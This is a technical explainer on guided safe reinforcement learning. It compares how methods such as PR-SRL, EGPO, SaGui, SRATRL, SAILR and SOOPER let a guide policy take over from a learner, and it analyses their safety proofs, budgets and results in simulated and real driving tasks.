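The helicopter's crashes came late in training, after the learner had moved away from the guide's behaviour. In the pole-balancing task, failures were more common early, with 126 in the first 4,000 attempts and 117 in the next 8,000. García and Fernández explain that the pole-balancing guide often came close to failure itself, so small changes to its actions could drop the pole. The helicopter guide stayed well away from failure. A cautious guide can therefore keep early training safe but may not prevent later failures.

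The known region's safety also depends on conditions staying as they were when the guide built it. In another parking test, García and Fernández tripled the random disturbance to the steering after the copying stage and set σ to zero, so the learner no longer experimented. Its policy had never collided before the change, but now it collided repeatedly.

#### A gradual trigger

A trigger that is either on or off may come too late. By the time a helicopter leaves the known region, it may already be falling too fast for the guide to save it. García and Fernández (2019), in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore made the guide more likely to act as the state becomes less familiar. They used π-reuse, but replaced the fixed schedule for ψ with a probability that depends on d:

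$$p(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left[k(d/\theta - 1) + 1\right]}}$$

(The formula printed in the paper subtracts the final 1 instead of adding it. That would make the guide act later, the opposite of what García and Fernández describe.)

The parameter k sets how sharply the probability rises. With k = 6, the guide acts with probability 0.7% in a state identical to a stored one, 12% halfway to the threshold, 73% at the threshold and 98% at one and a half times the threshold. With k = 1, it acts half the time even in a state identical to a stored one. As k grows, the rule approaches the on-off trigger of PI-SRL. The agent chooses randomly between guide and learner at every step, so the learner can regain control at the next step.

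The new algorithm, PR-SRL, also skips the copying stage. It starts with no stored cases, so the guide chooses every action at first, then a smaller share as the known region grows.

In the helicopter task, PR-SRL caused no crashes with k = 1, 3 or 6, but some with k = 12. Each setting had ten runs of 5,000 episodes. With k = 6, the learner also earned about as much reward as it did with PI-SRL, which caused crashes. In the company simulator, PR-SRL caused no bankruptcies at the three lower values of k and some at the highest.

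Adding the 1 in the exponent was important because it reduced the number of steps in which the learner acted despite being in an unknown state. With k = 12, García and Fernández counted about 122 such steps per helicopter episode without the 1 and about 47 with it. Without the 1, some crashes occurred even at lower values of k.

The helicopter result is strong evidence for this simulator, but the settings came partly from earlier failures. García and Fernández took the value of σ from their PI-SRL experiments, where it had given the best reward but also caused crashes. For a new task, they recommend starting with small values of σ and k and raising them gradually until the policy is good enough. On a real helicopter, the designer wouldn't know beforehand which increase would cause the first crash.

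Both algorithms also need a safe guide. When García and Fernández used one that occasionally crashed, PR-SRL still learned a nearly optimal policy and crashed far less often than PI-SRL, but it did not avoid crashes completely. With a guide that crashed constantly, both algorithms learned much worse policies.

Finally, the distance between states has to reflect how similar the situations are. García and Fernández limit their method to tasks where nearby states require similar actions. The helicopter's state consists of 12 measurements, such as position and speed, so straight-line distance worked. That distance would probably work badly on raw camera images, because two almost identical pictures can differ in the one small object the robot has to avoid.

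### Checking an action before the agent takes it

In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) used the learner's proposed action to decide when the guide takes over. The guide in their method, EGPO, is an expert driving policy. At each step the learner proposes an action, and if the expert would have been very unlikely to choose it, the expert's action replaces it. Because this check happens before the action is carried out, a good expert can prevent even the first harmful action.

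Suppose the guide on the five-square table gives driving over the edge a probability near zero and treats the other four actions as equally good. The guide would replace one in five of an untrained learner's actions, and the robot would never fall.

But an improbable action can be safe. If the guide almost always moves right toward the parcel, waiting, moving left and pushing against the wall are improbable too. The guide would replace four in five of the learner's actions, and only a quarter of those replacements would prevent a fall. A guide that strongly favors one action therefore leaves the learner little freedom to try harmless alternatives.

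In simulated driving, EGPO kept the safety cost of training episodes close to zero, lower than when the expert drove alone. The expert intervened often at first, then less often as the learner began to choose actions the expert would accept. In tests after training, the learner completed 85% of its drives, with an average cost of 0.56 per episode. This cost was higher than in training, so the expert's interventions probably provided some of the safety in training.

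Peng and colleagues also trained a policy purely by imitation, on 250,000 steps of the expert's driving. It had a lower test cost than EGPO, but this may be because it drove slowly and often failed to finish. It averaged 15 km/h, compared with 27.5 km/h for EGPO.

### Switching after the first harm

EGPO needs a guide that can already perform the target task. Yang and colleagues designed their goal-free guide, SaGui (short for "safe guide"), for cases where nobody knows the task in advance.

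#### Training a guide without a goal

During training, the guide receives a cost for unsafe events but no reward for reaching a goal. A policy trained only to avoid cost could stand still, so Yang and colleagues reward the guide for the distance it moves at each step and for varying its actions, and require it to keep its expected cost within a budget. They train it with SAC-Lagrangian, which, like PPO-Lagrangian, automatically adjusts its penalty on cost.

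To test the movement bonus, Yang and colleagues trained another guide that was rewarded only for varied actions. This guide was also safe, but it explored a much smaller area. Learners stayed safe with either guide but found a good policy in fewer steps with the one that moved more. This fits Uchendu and colleagues' view that the states a guide reaches matter a great deal.

#### Two rules for sharing control

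Yang and colleagues tried two ways of combining this guide with a learner. The first, *linear decay*, has no danger trigger. The guide's probability of acting starts at 1 and falls steadily during training. At first the agent chooses between guide and learner at every step, but as training continues, it increasingly makes one choice for the whole episode. If both changes take the full length of training, then at the halfway point the guide controls about a quarter of episodes entirely, the learner controls another quarter entirely, and the two share the steps about equally in the rest.

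The second rule is *control switch*. The learner starts every episode and acts until it incurs a cost, and the guide then acts until the episode ends. The guide therefore takes over only after the first harm has occurred.

Suppose the robot on the five-square table uses control switch with a guide that never falls. An untrained learner acts for about 5 of the 20 steps on average, and the expected number of falls drops from 4 to 0.99, just inside a budget of 1. If the learner improves until it drives over the edge 1% of the time, it acts for about 18 steps and the robot falls about 0.18 times per episode. So the learner gains control as it becomes safer, and the designer doesn't need to set a schedule.

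But the untrained learner still causes a fall in 99% of episodes. Without the tether, the robot would already be on the floor when the guide took over. Control switch suits problems where the first unsafe event is tolerable and the aim is to prevent many more. It can't meet a limit of 0.05 falls until the learner is quite safe.

#### Tests in Safety Gym

Yang and colleagues tested both rules in their three navigation environments, which they built with Safety Gym, the software used for Ray and colleagues' benchmark. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, and each unsafe interaction had a cost of 1.

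| Environment | Robot | Objects to avoid | What moves between episodes | Cost budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Point robot | 1 hazard | Only the robot's starting place | 5 |
| Semi-dynamic | Car | 4 hazards, 4 vases | The robot and the goal | 8 |
| Dynamic | Point robot | 8 hazards, 1 vase | Everything | 25 |

These budgets allowed for a first mistake and for the guide's recovery from it. Yang and colleagues trained the guide to stay within budget even when it took over just after an unsafe event.

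Only control switch and a version of EGPO kept the average cost within budget throughout training. Linear decay went over budget in the two harder environments. The standard algorithms that learned from scratch were unsafe at first in every environment and never became safe in the dynamic one.

The comparison with EGPO is not fully direct because Yang and colleagues modified the method. In their version, once the learner began to act unsafely, the expert kept control for the rest of the episode instead of checking each action separately. They also used an expert trained on the target task, including its goal. This expert gave EGPO high returns from the start, but control switch soon reached similar returns with a guide trained without the goal.

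The difference was larger when the learners acted alone. With control switch, the finished learner was safe and performed well in all three environments, which Yang and colleagues attribute partly to an extra reward for imitating the guide. The finished EGPO learner was not safe without its expert. This may be partly because the original EGPO trains the learner to need fewer interventions, and Yang and colleagues replaced that aim with the cost budget.

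A learner that chose every action itself went over budget early in training. In the static environment, Yang and colleagues also tried letting the guide choose every action. Training was then safe, but the learner did not end up with a policy that was both safe and good at the task. The learner therefore seems to need both practice choosing actions and protection from dangerous ones. Control switch provides these, though one simple environment is limited evidence for a general rule.

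### A trigger that adapts during training

A fixed trigger may be too strict for a learner that has improved. In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the control switch with a threshold that changes during training. They applied their method, SRATRL, to a simulated car changing lanes on a highway. As in SaGui, the guide had trained in a simpler environment, where it was rewarded for distance moved and did not know the target lane.

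The cost depends on how closely the car drives to its neighbours. If the gap is g metres and the car's speed is v metres per second, the cost is

$$c = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{g}{1.2\,v}\right)$$

so it is zero whenever the gap is at least 1.2 seconds of driving. At 20 metres per second, this is 24 metres. A gap of 18 metres has a cost of 0.25 and a gap of 12 metres has a cost of 0.5.

The learner controls the car at the start of each episode. When the cost at one step exceeds a threshold τ, the guide takes over at the next step and keeps control until the episode ends. The switch happens after the car has driven too close, but it can still happen before a crash. This is an advantage over a cost that counts only crashes, and it comes from how Huang and colleagues defined the cost. The switching rule is otherwise the same as in SaGui.

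#### How the threshold changes

After each block of 4,000 training steps, the algorithm updates the threshold:

$$\tau_{\text{new}} = \tau + \kappa\,(r^{*} - \hat r)$$

Here r̂ is the recent share of steps that the guide took, r* is a reference share and κ sets the size of the change. The algorithm keeps τ between zero and a set maximum. Huang and colleagues used κ = 0.5 and got the best results with r* = 0.05. With these values, if the guide has been taking 25% of the steps, τ falls by 0.1 and the guide takes over at smaller costs. If it has been taking 1%, τ rises by 0.02 and the learner gets more freedom.

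This rule does not hold the guide's share at 5%. A lower threshold leads to more interventions, which lower the threshold further, until the learner drives well enough to break the cycle. Similarly, fewer interventions raise the threshold, which makes interventions rarer still. The guide's share is also an ambiguous measure of safety, since it may be low because the learner drives well or only because the threshold has become lenient. The cost of the learner's own steps would measure safety more directly.

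Huang and colleagues also prove that the return of the guide and learner together differs from the guide's own return by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,(1-\omega)\,R_{\max}\sqrt{-\log\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

R_max is the largest possible reward per step, δ is the smallest probability the learner gives to any action, and ω is roughly the share of the disagreement between guide and learner that falls in steps the guide controls. The bound is very loose, though more intervention tightens it. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, any two policies' returns already differ by at most 100 R_max. The car has five actions, so δ is at most 0.2, and the bound falls below 100 R_max only when ω is above about 99.4%. The bound also limits return, not cost, so it is not a safety guarantee of the kind some other triggers have.

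#### Results in light and heavy traffic

Huang and colleagues trained each method for 500,000 steps and tested the policies in low, medium and high traffic, with 100 episodes for each random seed. PPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian had no guide. The fine-tuned policy started as a copy of the guide and continued training. The last two columns show averages across the three traffic levels.

| Method | Crashes per 100 episodes (low / medium / high) | Cost per episode | Speed (m/s) |
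|---|---|---|---|
| SRATRL | 1 / 1 / 2 | 0.12 | 21.7 |
| EGPO | 1 / 3 / 4 | 0.61 | 20.9 |
| Fine-tuned guide | 2 / 3 / 5 | 0.84 | 20.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5 / 5 / 6 | 0.72 | 20.3 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 6 / 8 / 9 | 1.82 | 20.9 |

Huang and colleagues report 75% fewer crashes than PPO-Lagrangian (1.3 per 100 episodes, compared with 5.3) and 6.9% higher speed. Both figures come from these tests, so they describe the finished policy, not the training. SRATRL's result in medium traffic matches the one they give elsewhere for the finished learner, so the guide was not helping. The lead over EGPO is smaller, and with 100 episodes per seed, a difference of one or two crashes could be chance.

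In Huang and colleagues' training curves, SRATRL had the lowest cost for most of training and a low crash rate, and its guide intervened less often than EGPO's. These results support the claim of safer learning, but the 75% figure doesn't measure safety during training.

The finished learner also improved on its guide. In medium traffic, both crashed in 1% of episodes, but the learner drove at 21.8 metres per second, compared with 18.8 for the guide driving alone. Before training, the learner had crashed in 75% of episodes.

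All the methods did worse in a test with recorded traffic from US Highway 101. SRATRL crashed in 9% of episodes, compared with 10% for the fine-tuned guide, 11% for EGPO, 15% for PPO-Lagrangian and 39% for SAC-Lagrangian. Its crash rate was 40% lower than PPO-Lagrangian's, down from 75% lower before. The other cars followed their recorded paths and could not react to the learner, which may have made crashes harder to avoid than on a real road.

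#### Intervention without the other components

SRATRL also rewards the learner for choosing actions the guide favours, and adjusts how much it learns from each of the guide's actions. When Huang and colleagues replaced the adaptive threshold with a fixed intervention setting, crashes in medium traffic rose from 1 to 6 per 100 episodes. When they also removed the extra reward and the adjustment, leaving only fixed intervention by the guide, the finished learner crashed in 34% to 39% of episodes.

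That is far worse than the 5% to 6% for PPO-Lagrangian, which never had a guide. This may be because the guide took over whenever driving became difficult, so the learner got little practice recovering from its own mistakes.

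## Proving that safety holds throughout learning

A trigger such as an unfamiliar state or a first collision may work well in tests, but it puts no limit on the harm a learner can do somewhere new. To prove such a limit, a designer has to know how much harm the guide would do if it took over from any state the learner might reach. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can certify any policy as safe without assumptions about how the environment behaves.

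### Comparing the learner's action with the guide's

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, proved a guarantee of this kind for a method called SAILR. It uses an estimate Q_c(s, a) of the expected cost if the agent takes action a in state s and the guide acts from then on. The guide replaces the learner's action when that action looks worse than the guide's own by more than a threshold η:

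$$Q_c(s,a) - Q_c(s,\text{guide}) > \eta$$

Wagener and colleagues assume that an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there. Entering incurs a cost of 1, so the expected cost is a discounted probability of entering an unsafe state.

Suppose the robot on the five-square table has no tether and the guide never falls. If the learner tries to drive over the edge, the guide steps in. The learner may wait, move left or push against the wall, even if the guide would always move right, because the guide can still continue safely after any of these actions. EGPO's check would have replaced all three.

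SAILR compares two costs because the guide can't always prevent failure. If the robot is already sliding and would fall 90% of the time even under the guide, an action that also leads to a fall 90% of the time is no worse, so the learner may take it.

Whenever the guide overrides the learner, SAILR records the learner's proposed action as if it had ended the episode with a reward of −1. Any standard algorithm can train on these records without a separate cost constraint, and the learner learns to prefer actions that the guide would not override.

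During training, the expected cost exceeds the estimate for the guide alone by at most

$$\frac{\eta + e}{1-\gamma}$$

where e is the largest error, in the unsafe direction, that the cost estimates make over a single step. These small allowances add up quickly. With γ = 0.99, a total of 0.001 for η + e adds up to 10 percentage points to the probability of harm, and a total of 0.01 removes the guarantee altogether. After training, the learner acting alone has the same bound plus a term for how far its training fell short of the optimum.

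In simulation, SAILR broke the safety limits far less often during training than standard constrained methods. One test with a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, showed that safe training doesn't guarantee a safe learner. Wagener and colleagues triggered the guide with a simple rule based only on the predicted height of one body part after the next action. The robot never broke the limit in training, but it was consistently unsafe once the guide was removed. They think that in some states every action triggered the guide, so the learner had no acceptable action to learn.

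The guarantee takes the quality of the cost estimates as given, although an agent in an unknown environment must first obtain them. It also allows the learner's return to fall short of the best policy's by up to 2P/(1 − γ), where P is the discounted probability that the best policy would trigger the guide. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the highest possible return is 100, and a P of 0.1 allows a shortfall of 20. Wendl and colleagues object that SAILR gives no conditions under which the guide's interventions would die out over time.

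### Checking whether the guide could still finish within budget

Wendl and colleagues' own method, SOOPER, fills both gaps by learning a model of the environment that keeps track of its own uncertainty. In each episode n it works as follows:

1. **Model.** For every state and action, the model gives a predicted next state μ_n(s, a) and an uncertainty σ_n(s, a). Any dynamics that stay within β_n σ_n of the prediction count as plausible, where β_n sets the width of the band.
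2. **Pessimistic cost.** The algorithm estimates the cost of taking an action and then handing over to the guide, assuming the worst plausible dynamics.
3. **Switch.** Before each step, it adds this estimate to the cost so far. If the total is below the budget, the learner acts. Otherwise the guide takes over and keeps control until the episode ends.
4. **Update.** It adds the new experience to its data, refines the model and retrains the learner in simulation.

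Searching through every plausible model for the worst one would be intractable. SOOPER instead runs the guide in the predicted dynamics and adds a penalty wherever the model is unsure:

$$\bar Q_n(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{guide}}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \big(c(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\,\lVert\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\rVert\big)\Big]$$

If λ is large enough, this is never lower than the true worst case. With c_{<t} for the discounted cost before step t, the learner acts only if

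$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, \bar Q_n(s_t,a_t) < d$$

For example, suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 6 and the discount γ^t is 0.8, as it is after about 22 steps with γ = 0.99. If the estimate for the learner's next action is 4, the total is 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 9.2, and the learner acts. If the estimate is 6, the total is 10.8, and the guide takes over.

The estimate of 6 might consist of 4 for expected cost and 2 for uncertainty. If later episodes reduce the uncertainty part to 0.5, the estimate falls to 4.5. The same action in the same situation then gives 6 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 9.6, and the learner is allowed to take it. The guide therefore takes over less often as the model improves, without a preset schedule. With SaGui's control switch, the guide also stays in charge for the rest of the episode, but it takes over only after the first harm, whereas SOOPER switches based on predicted cost.

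### Why the learner outgrows the guide

SOOPER trains the learner in episodes simulated with the model. These episodes end where the real switch would hand control to the guide, and the learner then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the guide would earn from there.

Suppose a risky route would earn 12 if uninterrupted, but it triggers the switch to the guide, which would then earn 6. A safe route earns 9 without triggering the switch. If simulated episodes continued past the switch, the learner would choose the risky route for its 12, and in reality the guide would take over every time. Because simulated episodes end at the switch, the learner compares 6 with 9 and takes the safe route. If no safe route earned more than 6, the learner would do best to leave the guide in charge.

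The final reward also makes the comparison fairer than SAILR's fixed −1, which is the same penalty whether the guide goes on to do the task well or badly. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings in two of their tasks, costs stayed high and the learner did not reach the best safe performance. With the early endings in place, the guide had to step in less and less often.

There is one more obstacle. At first the model is so uncertain that the best policy may look unsafe, and a learner that only pursues reward may never gather the data that would clear it. Wendl and colleagues explain that earlier methods dealt with this in a separate phase of pure exploration, during which the agent ignored its task. SOOPER adds a bonus to the simulated reward for visiting places where the model is unsure:

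$$\tilde r(s,a) + (\lambda_{\text{explore}} + \lambda_{\text{expand}})\,\lVert\sigma_n(s,a)\rVert$$

Here r̃ is the simulated reward, including the final reward at the switch. The learner can take the risks this encourages because a simulated crash harms nobody, and the switch still applies on the real system.

### The two theorems and their assumptions

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the combined policy of learner and guide, written π̄_n, keeps its expected cost within budget in every episode:

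$$J_c(\bar\pi_n) \le d \quad \text{for all } n = 1,\dots,N$$

The proof goes step by step. At the start, the guide alone would stay within budget. The learner acts only after a check confirms that the guide could take over afterwards and still finish within budget on average. At the next step, either the learner's new action passes the same check or the guide takes over, as the previous check allowed. Either way, the agent can still finish within budget on average.

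The second theorem concerns *regret*, the return the agent loses over all N episodes by not following the best safe policy π* from the beginning:

$$R(N) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\bar\pi_n)\big) \le O\big(\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}\big)$$

Γ is the maximum information about the dynamics that roughly N log N observations could provide. It grows with N, and the average regret per episode is guaranteed to shrink toward zero only if Γ grows more slowly than roughly the seventh root of N, which it does for very smooth dynamics. If Γ were constant, 100 times as many episodes would produce only ten times as much total regret, so the average per episode would fall to a tenth.

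The theorems rest on these assumptions:

- **A safe guide.** The guide stays within budget under every model that is plausible before learning starts. It must also cost no more than the best policy from every state.
- **Smooth dynamics.** A small change in state or action changes the next state, the reward, the cost and the model's uncertainty by at most a known multiple. The dynamics also belong to a family of smooth functions, with a known limit on how complicated they can be.
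- **Calibrated uncertainty.** With probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics lie inside the model's error bands everywhere and in every episode.
- **Simple noise.** Random disturbances are independent and follow a normal distribution.

The first assumption is the hardest for the designer to meet. Someone who trains a guide in a simulator has to know how far the simulator can be from reality and make the guide safe across that range. If the designer allows for a pole up to 10% longer than in the simulator and the real one is 20% longer, the theorem no longer applies, even if the guide remains safe. If the guide has a higher cost than the best policy, the learner may find only the best policy it can reach safely from the guide.

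The regret theorem is also a poor basis for planning an experiment. It shows that the average loss eventually shrinks, but it gives no realistic estimate of how many episodes that takes, because its big-O bound hides a factor of exp(D²/2s²). Here D is the width of the action range and s is the spread of the guide's random choices. For a single action between −1 and 1 and a spread of 0.2, this factor is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹.

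### Harm that the guarantee permits

In the safety theorem, 1 − δ is the probability that the model's error bands are right. If they are, the *expected* cost of each episode is within budget, but single episodes can still exceed it. With δ = 0.05 and a budget of 1 fall, an average of one fall per episode would satisfy the theorem, so it does not imply that 95% of episodes will pass without a fall.

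SOOPER can even let the learner cause harm that the model predicts with certainty. Suppose the tethered robot on the table has a perfect model, a guide that never falls, a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and a budget of 1. Counting steps from 0, a fall at step 0 would have a discounted cost of exactly 1, so the guide takes over. At step 1, the same fall would have a discounted cost of only 0.9, so the learner may drive over the edge. If the learner behaves well through step 14 and then drives over the edge at each of the last five steps, its total discounted cost is 0.84, and the guide never intervenes. Wendl and colleagues added up costs without discounting in their experiments, so late harm counted in full.

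A smaller budget closes this loophole. The last step of the episode has a discount of 0.9¹⁹, or 0.135, so any budget below that makes the switch block every fall the model can predict. If falls are partly random, the budget has to be smaller still. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a correction for discounting, which amounts to keeping the expected discounted cost at or below pγ^T, where T is the last step of the episode. This is enough to keep the chance of any unsafe state within p. Limiting the chance of a fall on the table to 5% this way means a budget of 0.05 × 0.135, or about 0.007 falls, though some policies that exceed this budget also meet the 5% limit.

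When the budget is this small, the guide takes over even if the cost is only slightly uncertain. A designer who wants to rule out nearly all harm therefore needs a much more accurate model and a much safer guide. Otherwise, the learner will rarely get to act.

SAILR's bound is easier to interpret for a robot without a tether, because harm can happen only once and the expected cost is already a discounted probability. When harm can repeat, an average is less informative, and *SHAPO* (2026) treats avoiding policies with rare, very high-cost episodes as a separate goal of safe exploration. Wendl and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues leave guarantees about individual states for future work.

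### Simulated tasks and a real race car

Wendl and colleagues ran their experiments with neural networks, to which the proofs don't fully apply. Their model is an ensemble of networks, and they measure uncertainty by how much the networks' predictions differ. The networks also learn the reward and the cost, which the main proof takes as known, though a further argument extends it to unknown rewards and costs under similar assumptions. An ensemble's error bands aren't guaranteed to contain the true values. If all the data come from a dry track, every network may make the same wrong prediction for a wet one, and the penalty for uncertainty would be close to zero on the wet track, where it is needed.

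The penalty weight λ differs too. The theorem's formula is

$$\lambda = \bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{k})\,\beta}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}}$$

where C̄ is a constant that is at least the largest possible cost of a step, k is the number of dimensions of the state and σ_noise is the size of the random disturbances. With γ = 0.99 and four dimensions, λ is 297 times C̄β/σ_noise, which would make nearly any uncertainty look unaffordable. In practice the designer chooses λ. Wendl and colleagues found that larger values kept the cost within budget more reliably, while smaller ones gave higher returns.

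#### Guides trained in the wrong conditions

Wendl and colleagues used five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a race car, and trained the guide under dynamics that differed from those the learner would face. The race car's guide, for example, learned in a simulator that ignored how tyres interact with the ground. They compared SOOPER with SAILR and two general constrained methods, all starting from the same guide, with five runs each.

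SOOPER stayed within budget throughout learning in all five tasks, and its final return matched or beat that of every other method that did so. Wendl and colleagues estimated each cost by averaging 128 episodes. This suits a guarantee about expected cost, but it can't show whether any single episode was terrible.

SOOPER also stayed within the safety limit in a Safety Gym navigation task, with a guide trained only on 2 million recorded transitions, and it earned more reward than the other methods. In another test, the learner had to swing up a pole using three small greyscale images at a time. It came close to the best possible performance without breaking the safety limit.

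Further tests added uniform random noise of up to 0.25 to actions between −1 and 1. This violates the assumption of simple noise, and the guides had trained without any noise. SOOPER still stayed within budget in all five tasks. This fits the safety proof, which depends more on the guide's ability to cope with the noise than on the noise's exact form.

Wendl and colleagues also tested their claim that a guide can help with exploration. They halved the size of the goal in a navigation task, which made it harder to find. Learners that started from scratch did not master the task within 200 episodes. A learner that started from the pretrained policy but used a simple braking rule as its backup stayed safe, but learned more slowly than SOOPER, which used the pretrained policy as both its starting point and its backup.

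#### On the physical car

The hardest test was a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The controller chose an action 60 times per second, despite delays in the motors and the tracking cameras. The guide was trained in a simulator, and learning continued on the real car. Over five runs, SOOPER reached about twice the guide's reward and kept the measured cost within the constraint throughout.

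In a second version, the guide trained on 25,000 recorded transitions from the real car, or about ten minutes of driving. SOOPER again improved on the guide without breaking the constraint.

These are among the more convincing results for guided exploration, because the car was real and the researchers measured safety during learning. But the safety constraint measured each tyre collision by the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle bump counted much less than a fast crash, and the car could touch the tyres and still satisfy the constraint. Five runs on one track are also weak evidence about rare failures.

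#### Testing a policy against many models

Vignola and colleagues, some of whom also worked on SOOPER, argue that SOOPER's penalty makes the agent too cautious and that its exploration bonus needs careful tuning. Their method randomly samples many complete models from the plausible ones and chooses a policy that stays within a slightly reduced budget in all of them. No guide takes over during an episode, but at least one policy must be safe under every model that is plausible at the start.

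The proof requires drawing enough random models that at least one is close to the truth. Suppose the state has four dimensions, the complexity limit is 2, and a random draw has a 5% chance of staying close to the average model in any one dimension. For 95% confidence, the formula requires about 1.4 billion models. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice.

They also tested a neural-network version on a race car, in three runs that started from recorded driving. It improved on the initial policy and stayed within budget throughout. A version that used only the average of the cost estimates, ignoring how much they disagreed, had higher costs during training.

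## Learning from actions that the guide chose

A guide can keep training safe but produce a learner that is unsafe without it, as happened with SAILR's simulated running robot. *Beyond Safe Execution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in simulated driving. During training, a planner checked every manoeuvre that the policy proposed and corrected those that broke its safety rules. The researchers then tested the policies without these corrections. One policy had spent a million steps learning only to choose actions that its *critic*, a learned estimate of the future reward or cost that follows an action, rated highly. It reached its destination safely in 42% of episodes. A policy that only imitated recorded driving, with no further practice, did so in 70%.

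The training data come from states the guide reaches, so a learner that later acts alone and drifts elsewhere has little experience to use. In jump-start reinforcement learning (JSRL), the learner's starting states can also change abruptly whenever the guide's part of the episode gets shorter. *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that in rocket landing the old and new starting states may not overlap at all, which can make the learner lose what it had learned.

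The critic must also estimate the value of actions that the guide never takes. Suppose a guide on the five-square table chooses every action and never falls. Every recorded cost is zero, so a critic that predicts zero cost for every action, including driving over the edge, fits the data perfectly. An agent that chose its own actions would eventually discover the mistake. Uchendu and colleagues note that the standard condition for learning from recordings is stricter than JSRL's, because the data must contain the good actions as well as the good states.

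Another problem with ordinary policy-gradient methods is that they assume the learner chose the action. Suppose actions A and B both earn a return of 1, and the learner gives A a probability of 0.05. When the learner chooses for itself, it raises A's score by 0.95 in 5% of cases and lowers it by 0.05 in the other 95%, so the average update is zero. If a guide chooses A half the time instead, the average update is 0.5 × 0.95 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.45, so the learner moves toward A even though A is no better than B.

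### How intervention widens the gap

Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, proved a limit on the mismatch in states. Let d_b(s) be the share of time that the behaviour policy spends in state s, with later steps discounted, and let d_L(s) be the same share for the learner acting alone. Adding up the absolute differences over all states gives 0 if the two distributions match and 2 if they have no states in common. The theorem is

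$$\lVert d_b - d_L\rVert_1 \;\le\; \frac{\omega\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_b}\,\lVert \pi_G(\cdot\mid s)-\pi_L(\cdot\mid s)\rVert_1$$

The expectation on the right is the average disagreement between the guide's and the learner's action probabilities, also on a scale from 0 to 2. The factor ω is the share of that disagreement that occurs in steps the guide controls, as in Huang and colleagues' bound on return.

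The proof uses the fact that the behaviour policy matches the learner except when the guide acts, when the mismatch is the full disagreement between guide and learner. The average mismatch per step is therefore ω times the average disagreement. A known lemma multiplies this by γ/(1 − γ), because one different action can change every state that follows.

With γ = 0.99 and an average disagreement of 0.2, the bound falls with ω as follows:

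| Share of disagreement in guided steps (ω) | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|
| 100% (the guide takes every step) | 19.8 |
| 50% | 9.9 |
| 10% | 1.98 |
| 5% | 0.99 |
| 1% | 0.20 |

The gap cannot exceed 2, so in this example the bound is useful only when ω is below about 10%. When ω is 1%, the share of time the agent spends in any group of states can differ by at most about 10 percentage points between training and acting alone.

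A guide that acts rarely can still have a high ω, because triggers tend to fire where the two policies disagree. If the guide takes 10% of the steps, and the disagreement is 1.5 on those steps and 0.1 on the rest, ω is 62.5%. A small gap doesn't show that the learner is safe, because a learner that nobody interrupts has a gap of zero even if it drives badly.

### Reweighting the guide's data

The standard correction for actions that another policy chose is the *importance weight*, which is the learner's probability of the action divided by the behaviour policy's:

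$$w(s,a)=\frac{\pi_L(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}$$

In the two-action example, A has a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and B has a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. Multiplying each update by its weight makes the average update zero again.

Very large weights let a few samples dominate training, so Yang and colleagues clip all weights to between 0.1 and 2 in SaGui. The weight of 0.1 for action A is unchanged. If the learner's probability were 0.001, the exact weight would be 0.002 and clipping would raise it to 0.1, so the sample would count 50 times as much as it should. If the learner's probability were 0.9 and the guide's 0.1, clipping would lower the weight from 9 to 2.

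These weights correct for the choice of action in a state but not for how often that state comes up. Correcting for that too would mean multiplying the weights of all the steps that led to the state. After ten steps with a weight of 0.1 each, the product is one ten-billionth, so the sample has almost no effect on learning.

SaGui's weights also correct less than their formula suggests. SaGui builds on soft actor-critic, which already uses the learner's own choice of next action when it updates the critic, so the guide's actions don't bias it the way they bias a plain policy gradient. The weights mostly determine how much each sample counts in an update. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this for SRATRL, which uses the same clipped ratio for the guide's steps and a weight of 1 for the learner's. They describe the ratio as a measure of compatibility between the two policies, not an unbiased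 correction.

SRATRL's weights seem to help. Removing them raised the trained learner's crashes in medium traffic from 1 to 5 per 100 episodes. In a simpler version with a fixed intervention setting and no reward for imitating the guide, adding the weights cut crashes from 39 to 21.

Both methods also store the guide's steps and the learner's steps separately, so the designer can set the mix in each training batch. SaGui always draws 25% from the guide's store and 75% from the learner's. On the five-square table with control switch, an untrained learner takes only about a quarter of the steps, so each of its steps would appear in training nine times as often as each of the guide's. In SRATRL, the guide's share of a batch depends on its recent share of control and shrinks as the guide withdraws.

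Both weighting schemes give the least weight to guide actions that the learner would almost never choose, even though early in training these may include the rescues it most needs to learn.

### Rewarding agreement with the guide

SaGui counters this with a reward for imitating the guide. At each step, the learner receives

$$r' = r + \beta\,\log \pi_G\big(a \mid \Xi(s)\big)$$

where Ξ removes the goal from the learner's observation, because the guide trained without one. The formula comes from penalising the divergence between the two policies, log(π_L/π_G). The part that contains π_L becomes an extra reward for varied actions, which soft actor-critic already includes.

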